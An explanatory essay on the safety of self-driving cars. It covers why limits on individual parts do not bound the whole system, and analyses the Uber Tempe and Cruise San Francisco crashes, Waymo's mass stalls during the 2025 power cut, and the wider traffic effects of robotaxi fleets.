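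A simulated model race car showed a different pattern. Its highest chance of an error was 6.9% over four right-hand bends but 33.8% over four left-hand bends. The steering program could drive any track perfectly when it knew the car's true position, so the difference came from perception. A developer could use the car on clockwise tracks while improving the perception network for left turns. Watson and colleagues warn that the probabilities come from highly simplified models and should be taken with "a grain of salt".

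### How far this is from city driving

TaxiNet has one line to follow and no traffic. Watson and colleagues described its position and heading with 15 combinations, and had more than 1,000 bright images for the most common one. If each of ten road users near a car also needed only 15 combinations, the scene would have 15¹⁰, or nearly 600 billion. Engineers could group the many that would behave alike, but each grouping is an assumption that needs justifying. Badithela and colleagues left moving road users to future work. In a city, pedestrians also respond to the car, so the car's errors change what it has to perceive next.

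Some of this work has been tested on a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated while crossing. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they paused. The team then repeated selected cases on the track with a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

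Most of the predicted dangers were real, which is encouraging for finding faults, but the results are much weaker support for a risk budget. That is because about one in 15 of the cases that looked safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, in a single scenario with three adjustable numbers and one pedestrian walking in a straight line, while the budget allowed perception one fatal oversight in 100 million encounters.

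### What end-to-end models change

All these calculations need a point between perception and planning where engineers can read the estimates, count the errors and substitute the true values. An end-to-end model may have no such point. The perception and planning rows of the risk budget then merge into one, "the network chooses an unsafe path", with a share of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The team can no longer support that figure with separate evidence about perception and planning.

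One requirement developers can still place on the network itself is that two nearly identical images lead to nearly identical steering. For small networks, they can sometimes prove that this holds. But a network can meet this requirement and still steer towards a cyclist in both images.

The argument for specifying the whole vehicle is stronger here, because a rule about distances applies just as well to a car without separate parts. The toolkit that found the orange vehicle treats the simulator as a black box, so it could test an end-to-end model in the same way. Testing would show that the car crashes near orange vehicles, but it would be much harder to tell whether the network had failed to detect the cones or had detected them and steered badly.

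Many end-to-end models still output a list of objects, but requirements on that list help only if the car's path depends on it. A network could list a cyclist correctly and still compute the path from other internal signals that omit the cyclist. Engineers can test for this by deleting the cyclist from the list and seeing whether the path changes. If it doesn't, even a perfect detection score for the list is no evidence that the car will avoid the cyclist.

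## Why limits on the parts do not add up to a limit on the whole

The risk budget for a whole car included a share for causes that nobody had listed. The size of that share could only be a guess, and better tests of the parts can't replace that guess.

Suppose a car has five parts, which handle localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each has a limit, meaning a requirement on its behaviour, such as "report every obstacle within 11 metres". On any trip that ends in harm, either at least one part broke its limit, or every part kept its limit and the car did harm anyway. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than their separate chances added together, so

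P(harm) ≤ P(part 1 breaks its limit) + … + P(part 5 breaks its limit) + P(harm while every part keeps its limit).

If each part breaks its limit on at most one trip in 10,000, the first five terms add up to at most one in 2,000. The last term could be much smaller or much larger than that, and no test of a single part bounds it. A perception test, for example, counts only perception errors.

If the last term is large, improving the parts hardly helps. For example, if it is one in 500, the limit for the whole car is one in 400, and making every part ten times more reliable improves that limit only to about one in 490.

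### What a proof does to the last term

Assume-guarantee contracts look like a way to remove the last term. Engineers can sometimes prove that the car does no harm of a certain kind if every part keeps its contract and the world is as the contracts assume. Any remaining harm of that kind needs a false assumption, so

P(harm while every part keeps its limit) ≤ P(the assumptions about the world fail).

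The braking contracts in the previous section assumed a dry road. If the road is wet on one trip in 20, the lowest limit the proof can give for the last term is one in 20, which is 100 times the sum for the five parts. Most wet trips end safely, so the true figure is much lower, but the proof doesn't show how much lower. The team could write another contract for wet roads, with weaker braking and a lower speed. The conditions left outside the proof would then be rarer ones, such as black ice or spilt diesel. Repeating this can make the last term small, but someone still has to estimate how often the remaining assumptions fail, and analysing the car can't provide that estimate because it depends on roads and weather.

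David Manheim's proposal to surround a learned driver with proven software has the same gap, because it treats the risk of causing a crash as no greater than the risk of a hardware failure, which sets the last term to zero. In both crashes described below, the sensors registered the pedestrian and investigators reported no hardware failure. Neither car had the kind of safety check Manheim proposes, but a check that used either car's picture of the road would have made the same mistakes.

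### How a car can do harm when every part keeps its limit

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish component failures from "system failures", in which components work as required but interact in a way nobody anticipated. Such failures can happen on the road.

Teams often leave an assumption unstated because it seems too obvious to write down. Suppose the perception team measures distances from the lidar on the roof, but the planning team assumes they are measured from the front bumper, 2 metres further forward. The planner triggers full braking when the reported distance is 11 metres, which leaves 9 metres between the bumper and the obstacle. The car needs nearly 10 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though both parts pass their own tests.

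Parts can also have conflicting goals. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a planner that recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency braking system can't tell a box from a boulder, so it slams on the brakes at the last moment. Each response is reasonable by itself, but a driver following closely may run into the back of the car.

A third source is feedback from the car's own actions. When developers test a prediction network on recorded traffic, they measure its error rate only for situations in which the car made the recorded moves. When the car edges out from behind the double-parked van to get a better view, the driver coming the other way may swerve towards the pavement. The network may have correctly predicted what that driver would have done if the car had stayed where it was.

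Finally, a self-driving car can meet situations that nobody listed. A burst water main might wash away the road beside the van and leave the hole full of water. Even if perception detects every road user and prediction is right about all of them, the car could drive into the hole because no part had to check that the road was still there. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) cites an analysis that names 176 types of hazard for self-driving cars. A longer list would help, but nobody could show that it was complete.

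### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The car would have needed about 29 metres to stop at the hardest braking its software allowed, 7 metres per second squared.

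The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software made of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
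| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each time it relabeled the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object. When the label stayed the same, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It tracked her for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road.

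The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it determined that this would no longer work. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had designed the software to delay any emergency braking for one second while the software checked the danger or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Full braking from 1.2 seconds would have reduced that to under 30 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

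The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, with ideal sensors. Its own system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

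The sensors worked, and the prediction software, the one-second delay and switching off Volvo's automatic braking all did what their designers intended. The classifier and the operator failed. The classifier never labelled the victim a pedestrian, and the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

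Whether this crash belongs in the last term of the inequality depends on what the classifier was required to do. If its limit was an average accuracy over many objects, it may well have met that limit. Changing the woman's label or discarding her past positions would have done little harm alone, so someone had to look at both parts together to see the danger.

### San Francisco, 2023

The crash on 2 October 2023 involved an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the vehicles to engineers, and the consultancy Exponent covered the technical causes in an accompanying study. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from both documents.

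The robotaxi and a Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and it kept accelerating while she crossed in front of it. Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's forecasts were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but its software did not check for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

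She entered the lane about 6.6 metres ahead of the robotaxi. Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking at once. It instead sent its braking command half a second later, in response to something occupying the road ahead, and hit her at 30 km/h. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.

The robotaxi set off again about a twentieth of a second later, because Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions to avoid standing in traffic. It dragged the woman for about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. It stopped only because one of its wheels was spinning against her body, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's ability to move. Otherwise, it might have gone on for 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

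According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the decision to three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its position. Koopman adds that the car's body largely hid her from the lidar because she was so close. The collision detector then reported a side impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

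Exponent found no broken hardware or software. The emergency braking responded correctly to an object that the car couldn't identify, and the pull-over worked as designed. The errors were in the parts that track people, interpret impacts, and estimate the car's position. But the pull-over's design depended on those parts correctly locating an injured person just when the sensors were least able to detect one.

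The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a person, and then lost track of them, should at least need permission from remote staff before it moves.

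### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

The crash also illustrates a problem with backup systems, which is that some situations are hard for every system. If a car is safe as long as either of two systems works, and each misses a hazard once in 10,000 encounters, multiplying the rates suggests that both miss it once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this argument "simplistic". They doubt, for example, that any developer's tests had included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

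Even very rare hard situations can make it badly wrong to multiply two systems' failure rates. Suppose each system misses a hazard once in 10,000 encounters overall, but one encounter in 100,000 is so strange that each has a 50% chance of missing the hazard, independently of the other. Both miss it in a quarter of those strange encounters, or one in 400,000 encounters overall, which is 250 times as often as multiplication predicts. The strange encounters account for only a twentieth of each system's own errors, so testing the systems separately would hardly reveal them.

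The inequality doesn't have this weakness, because adding chances doesn't assume independence. If one cause, such as a power cut, makes all five parts break their limits on the same trips, the chance that at least one does so is one in 10,000. The sum, one in 2,000, is then too high, but it is still a valid upper limit. Multiplying can give a figure that is far too low, which is unacceptable in a safety argument.

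### Safety as a property of the system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system. On this view, reliable parts can make up a dangerous system, and preventing accidents mainly means controlling how the parts interact. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the harm and examines the commands that pass between people, software and machinery. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.

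The questions apply to both crashes. Withholding the brakes for a second is dangerous if the obstacle is real, and pulling over is dangerous if someone is under the car. An analyst can state either danger without knowing a failure rate or assuming that anything is broken. This is easier after reading the crash reports, and the method doesn't show that an analyst has found every dangerous command.

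Bloomfield and Rushby observe that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. In the Tempe crash, the system included the operator and Uber, which had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Uber could check whether operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The boundary can also be too narrow when it includes only one car. Sifakis and Harel describe four cars at a four-way stop that all obey the right-of-way rule and wait for one another indefinitely.

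Leveson's approach can reduce the last term of the inequality by finding interactions in time to remove them, but it doesn't quantify what remains. Sifakis and Harel also doubt that established risk analysis methods can work in surroundings as unpredictable as city traffic.

### A theorem about combining safe parts

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. The proof needs only three items, capabilities u₁ and u₂ and a forbidden outcome f, with one rule:

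u₁ and u₂ together lead to f.

A system with both u₁ and u₂ can reach f, but a system with only one of them can't. A check that tests u₁ and u₂ separately will therefore pass both and miss the danger.

Spera describes the example as "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have for decades studied harmless permissions that combine into a harmful one. The paper is about the combined capabilities of AI agents and doesn't mention driving. Its data come from software agents that use online tools.

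The logical pattern carries over to driving, and Uber's software fits it well. Let u₁ be "labels can change from moment to moment", u₂ be "a changed label erases past positions", and f be "the car can't tell that someone is crossing". The theorem deals only with what is possible, so it doesn't cover how often f happens. It also doesn't prove that any particular car contains such a pair.

Spera's further claim that better component design can't repair this kind of failure is too strong for driving. After the crash, Uber changed its prediction software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. Changing that one part prevents the combination, but the engineers had to know about the combination before they could see that the part needed changing.

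### Designing parts that do combine

Joseph Sifakis, who won a Turing Award for work on automatic verification, proposes choosing the parts so that if each is safe, the whole is safe, an approach called correctness by construction. In 2022, Sifakis and Harel judged it infeasible to formally verify the overall behaviour of systems like self-driving cars. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoid much of this difficulty by dividing the driving task instead of the software.

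Bozga and Sifakis sort everything the car may meet into three types of situation: following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. Each type has its own driving policy, which first limits the car's speed to manage the risk and then accelerates out of the situation. The critical cases involve few vehicles, typically the car itself, one that may cross its path, and one ahead of it beyond the crossing point. They prove that if each policy is safe for its own type, and the changes from one type to the next meet some simple conditions, the car drives safely through any sequence of these situations.

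This guarantee does answer the claim that safe parts never ensure a safe whole, but it depends on two assumptions. A separate module must supply a correct map of the surroundings, with every obstacle's position and speed, and other road users must follow the traffic rules. In Tempe, the software misread the scene and the woman was crossing where she shouldn't have been. In San Francisco, the woman was crossing against the signal and the software lost track of her. The guarantee would have covered neither crash, because both assumptions failed each time. It would shift most of the risk from planning to perception and other people's behaviour, which is useful mainly because engineers would then know where to look for it.

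### Simple guards and narrower conditions

Another reply is to put less trust in the learned parts and surround them with simpler guards, such as the RSS checker described earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is important where a guard gets its picture of the road. They criticize safety layers such as RSS when those layers rely on the main system's perception, because the guard then misses any pedestrian missing from the planner's picture.

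A guard with its own sensors and conventional software is easier to justify, but it can detect only crude facts, such as that something solid is ahead. Emergency braking also addresses only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes of human-driven cars into 37 categories. In San Francisco, a guard that looked only for obstacles ahead would not have prevented the pull-over, because the woman was underneath the car.

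Crude guards also brake abruptly and raise false alarms. Nuclear power stations use layers to deal with a similar problem. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts only if both fail to keep it there. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a middle layer with its own learned perception. Engineers couldn't fully vouch for this layer, but it could move the car away from the unidentified box early and gently, so that the car rarely needed its emergency brakes.

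Each added layer of protection brings new interactions. Uber's Volvo had its own braking system, developed separately from Uber's self-driving system, but Uber switched it off because the two interfered with each other. By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. Both systems could then run together, but only because engineers had designed how they would interact.

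Narrowing the operating conditions reduces the last term more directly, since a car can't have an accident in a situation it never enters. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to predict cyclists. For cars on open roads, Bloomfield and Rushby would divide the operating conditions into small regions, like those Koopman and colleagues proposed for RSS, and give each its own guard. For example, the guard could use radar and emergency braking in slow traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. They think recognising the current region may be simple enough to do without AI. This seems plausible for telling a motorway from a city street, but less so for telling a wet road from an icy one.

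### When the whole is easier to bound than its parts

A limit on the whole need not be built up from limits on the parts, and with a backup, the whole can meet a stricter limit than any part does. Suppose a car has two brake systems, each able to stop it alone, and each fails on at most one emergency stop in 10,000. Even if they share causes of failure, they can't both fail more often than either one does, so the car fails to stop at most once in 10,000 emergency stops. If engineers can also show that shared causes, such as a common power supply, affect at most one stop in a million, and that other failures are independent, the limit for the pair falls to about one in a million. Testing each system to one in 10,000 is feasible, but testing either to one in a million would take 100 times as many stops.

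Engineers can make a similar claim if the guard is simple enough to be free of faults. A guard that never fails can't fail at the same time as the planner. So if engineers are 99% confident that the guard is faultless, and the planner makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 decisions, they can put the chance of a dangerous choice getting past the guard at no more than one in a million per decision. This works for a guard that keeps a vehicle inside a mapped boundary, as conventional navigation can do for a drone, but not for one that has to recognise pedestrians.

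A speed cap avoids much of the calculation. If a separate limiter holds a car to 40 km/h, the car can't hit a stationary person faster than that, whatever its perception, prediction and planning do. That bound depends only on the limiter and the slope of the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a short loop in Pittsburgh and a cap of 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). A car at that speed has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 72 km/h. In Tempe, the car recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left, about 22 metres from the woman, but it needed about 27 metres to stop. At 40 km/h, it would have been about 13 metres away and needed about 9 to stop, if it braked at once.

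The lower speed may also have eased the conflict between braking in time and avoiding unnecessary braking. Uber had removed the one-second delay by then, and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased at speeds up to the cap, although a one-mile loop is a small sample. But the cap limits only the car's own speed. A lorry could still hit the car from behind at 80 km/h, and a low impact speed doesn't guarantee a minor injury. The Cruise robotaxi was moving at no more than 12 km/h while it dragged the woman along the road.

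## Specifying a fleet and its effect on traffic

A speed cap limits how hard one car can hit someone, but not how much hundreds of cars can disrupt a city's traffic. A car that stops when it is unsure and waits for advice delays a few people. When many cars did this in San Francisco on the same evening, they held up an ambulance and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

### The San Francisco power cut

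On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution.

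Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble with them. At 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

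Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) refer to about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

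More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure doesn't show how long the stops lasted, because the definition treats a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong. The harm came from the cases where cars failed to cross normally. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo counted 62 times that its roadside crews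 or tow trucks retrieved a car. Emergency workers had to move two cars themselves.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. The cars waited for confirmation as designed, just as the Cruise robotaxi pulled over as designed. But someone had specified that a car should wait however long the answer took, which made sense only while answers came quickly.

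### Why the requests piled up

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a small change in each car's behaviour can overwhelm the staff. On average,

staff needed = number of cars × length of a check ÷ time from one request to the next.

| 800 cars, invented figures | Requests per minute | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each car asks every 10 minutes, 30-second checks | 80 | 40 |
| Each car asks every minute, 30-second checks | 800 | 400 |
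| Each car asks every minute, 15-second checks | 800 | 200 |

Suppose the company has 40 staff when requests jump to one per car per minute. The staff can answer only 80 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every ten minutes. In that time, it drives for half a minute, waits nine minutes in the queue, and spends half a minute on the check. It therefore stands still 95% of the time, compared with 5% on an ordinary day.

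A large fleet is normally easy to staff, because different cars need help at unrelated times and the number of requests stays near the average. In ordinary conditions, 70 or more of the 800 cars would need help at once less than 0.001% of the time, so 70 staff would almost always be enough. In the power cut, 70 staff would have been less than a fifth of the number needed, because one event made cars across the fleet need help at once. The estimate fails because it assumes that requests are independent. Multiplying the failure rates of two sensors is wrong for the same reason if thick spray can blind both.

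The order in which remote staff answer the cars' requests for help also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that poor handling of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. For example, staff who answer requests in order of arrival may clear a car to go while it is still blocked by another robotaxi whose request came later. Someone has to treat the cars as one system to see which request to answer first. Smith also points out that the cars could get no remote help at all if a power cut took down wireless communications.

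Waymo's actual margin is hard to judge from outside. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars. If every check took 30 seconds and the staff did nothing else, they could answer each car once every 21 minutes. Waymo told the city that it can add staff as demand rises. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to say how often their cars request help.

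At the hearing, a city supervisor objected that some of the staff were in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference. This is plausible for the time cars spent in the queue, because they waited for minutes, while the typical one-way connection delay is about 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States.

### From a queue to a fleet requirement

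Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the invented example, if marking the region prevented nine out of ten requests, the staff needed would fall from 400 back to 40. This is probably better than hiring 360 more people for a rare event, but it also removes nine out of ten human checks.

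How much that reduces safety depends on how good the checks are. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Neither change amounts to a requirement on the fleet. Such a requirement might read, "If the traffic lights fail across a third of the city, no car waits more than three minutes for an answer." This is fairly easy to bound. Each car has at most one request open, so if staff answer in order and no check takes longer than 30 seconds,

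longest time to an answer ≤ number of cars × 30 seconds ÷ number of staff.

With 800 cars and 40 staff, a car waits at most 10 minutes for an answer, and 134 staff would reduce that limit to three. The calculation doesn't depend on how often the cars ask, so nobody has to predict what the next emergency will be like. But it assumes that the network works and that no other cities need the same staff. It also covers only the wait for an answer, and a car that has its answer may still be blocked by another car.

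### How a few automated cars can change traffic

Waymo's fleet affected traffic by accident during the power cut, but researchers have also tried to use automated cars to improve traffic, starting with stop-and-go waves. These waves form on a busy motorway when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and cars further back stop although nothing is blocking the road. An automated car can leave a larger gap and hold a steady speed, which gives everyone behind it in the lane a smoother drive.

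In *From sim-to-real*, Vinitsky (2022) modelled fuel use with a mid-size car of 1,743 kilograms. Each time such a car speeds up to 10 metres per second and brakes to a stop, it loses about 87 kilojoules as heat. At a steady 5 metres per second, it would cover the same distance in the same time without that loss. If one car in ten is automated, each has nine others behind it on average, so smoothing one wave could save about 870 kilojoules across the ten cars. Drivers who change lanes to fill the gap in front of the automated car would reduce the benefit.

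Vinitsky used reinforcement learning to train automated cars in several simulations. One was a scaled model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where lanes merge in stages. In an early version of this bottleneck, fewer vehicles got through when more than about 1,500 an hour arrived, because they got in one another's way. The automated cars learned to regulate how fast traffic entered the bottleneck, much as traffic lights on a motorway ramp do. Vinitsky tested shares of automated cars from 5% to 40% and found that they could improve the flow at both low and high shares. Repeated training runs at 40% were noticeably unstable, so having more automated cars did not make training easier.

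In a simulation of part of the I-210 motorway in Los Angeles, fuel economy improved sharply when 10% of cars were automated. The improvement persisted under likely changes in traffic speed and in the share of automated cars. But Vinitsky warns that the simulated traffic waves were "very unrealistic", so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about a real motorway.

Next, the researchers recorded driving on the I-24 motorway and used the recordings to build a simpler simulator, in which one automated car followed a recorded speed pattern with five simulated human drivers behind it. They then tested the trained software in real cars on the I-24, with a conventional program filtering its speed commands for safety. Vinitsky concludes that the cars can be used successfully and safely in such a test. This claim is narrower than the claim that they improve traffic on a whole motorway, which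 would require comparing the road with and without them on many days.

A single car that held back traffic would seem faulty. A passenger might wonder why it leaves such a large gap, and a reward based on progress would penalize the gap. Most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind, so a developer who scores each car separately has little reason to train this behavior.

### Which effects a developer should control for

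Routing advice that is good for one driver can also be bad when hundreds follow it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Los Gatos, a Californian town where routing software sent more drivers along a shortcut than the road could handle.

A fleet's developer could try to account for such effects, but the list has no obvious end. Gilbert (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises a proposal written with Snoswell, Dennis, McAllister and Wu for deciding which effects to include. They use "sociotechnical specification" to mean deliberating about a fleet's design in its political and economic context, including which features of the transport system its developer should control for. They sort the problems into three groups. Technical problems only need someone to implement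 a solution. Sociotechnical problems need more explanation or justification before a developer tries to control them. Social problems are ones that people have not yet agreed how to define.

Emissions show why the sorting is useful. A developer can measure how a fleet directly affects air quality, so that part is technical. Mining cobalt for the batteries harms people in poorer countries, and changing the car's software can't fix that. Fixing it requires different supply chains and political and legal decisions about them. Gilbert argues that even electric cars could increase greenhouse gas emissions if they made traffic so efficient that the roads could carry twice as many cars. Emissions per car would then have to fall by more than half for the total to fall.

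Induced traffic, the extra driving people do because driving has become easier, seems to belong in the middle group. Gilbert and co-authors think researchers could define ecological, financial and social measures for it, but that this needs more work. A 2019 estimate cited by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, is that households would drive between 2% and 47% more if everyone switched to privately owned automated cars. At 47%, emissions per kilometre would have to fall by 32% to keep total emissions from rising. Robotaxis could have quite different effects. In *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), the Eno Center for Transportation expects their effect on congestion to depend partly on whether they run on their own platforms or share a network with human drivers.

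Access to the road is even harder to specify. A fleet could make travel cheaper or share it more fairly, but people disagree about what a fair share is. In the doctoral thesis *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) tried to quantify one part of this problem. Suppose people visit a shop that sells healthy food if reaching it takes at most a few minutes longer than reaching the nearest shop that doesn't. A routing program could then earn a point for each home within that limit.

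If the limit is 5 minutes and a home is 18 minutes from the healthy shop and 10 from the other, the 8-minute difference earns the home no point. The fleet could earn the point by cutting the first trip to 14 minutes, but also by lengthening the second to 14, which helps nobody. Gilbert recognises this loophole and the charge of paternalism, but considers neither a sufficient reason to give up on such measures. Forbidding the program to lengthen any trip would close the loophole fairly easily. Paternalism is a stronger objection, because a more accurate formula would not answer it.

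### Who should decide

Many people would object that a robotaxi company has no business deciding who reaches which shop, or how fast traffic enters a bridge, because nobody elected it and it has an interest in rules that suit its own cars. Gilbert and the co-authors reply that designing for the public good doesn't entitle companies to take over roads or dictate policy. They want developers to sort out which matters they can reasonably take on, and other groups to use the same sorting to press their own interests. Companies would also have to answer to public officials, or the fleets would have to become public utilities. Gilbert admits that it is still unclear how companies and governments would coordinate.

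The reply is partly convincing. A large fleet's routes affect congestion whether or not anyone planned the effect, so ignoring traffic is also a choice with public consequences. But if developers sort the questions, they can label a political one "technical" and settle it themselves. Gilbert's thesis proposes a better safeguard by dividing the work. Developers would deliberate about what the model represents, transport planners about how the fleet affects the wider system, and public utilities commissions about what the service is for.

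Outsiders can help specify a fleet only if they know what it is meant to achieve. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a document called a Reward Report, which records what a system optimises, which measures its designers considered, why they chose the ones they did, and what would make them revise the choice. The designers keep updating the report and log the changes, because a system's effects can change after release even if its code doesn't. The intended readers include regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups.

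For dark traffic lights, an entry might have recorded that cars wait for confirmation, that the designers expect few requests and quick answers, and that they will review the rule whenever the fleet doubles. Waymo said after the power cut that it was adapting its checks to its current scale. A written condition could have prompted that review earlier. It would not have helped if nobody had thought to list the assumption, and a company that treats its data as a trade secret may not publish such a report. In January 2026, a Waymo representative initially refused to give the CPUC the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed its count of stops three weeks later.

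### Which complaints became requirements

San Francisco's transport and fire officials documented dozens of cases of self-driving cars blocking traffic in the months before the CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The city could do little more than complain, because state agencies hold most of the authority over the cars.

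Some of these concerns have since become formal requirements. AB 1777, a 2024 California law, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher had been on hold for 53 minutes. The law also covers electronic boundaries around emergency scenes. At the hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, but its representative would not commit to that.

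The CPUC's definition of a stoppage event comes from a 2024 decision on the data companies must report. Waymo still claims that the figures in its quarterly reports are confidential, so the public may not see them. In 2026, CPUC staff also asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May, according to a letter from CPUC (2026).

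Neither the phone line nor the count of stops limits how many cars may stand still at once. Senator Markey's office also found no federal standards for remote assistance, so no federal rule sets how many staff a fleet must have. He has asked the federal vehicle-safety agency to investigate and says he is working on legislation.

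## Testing a limit on the whole system with road evidence

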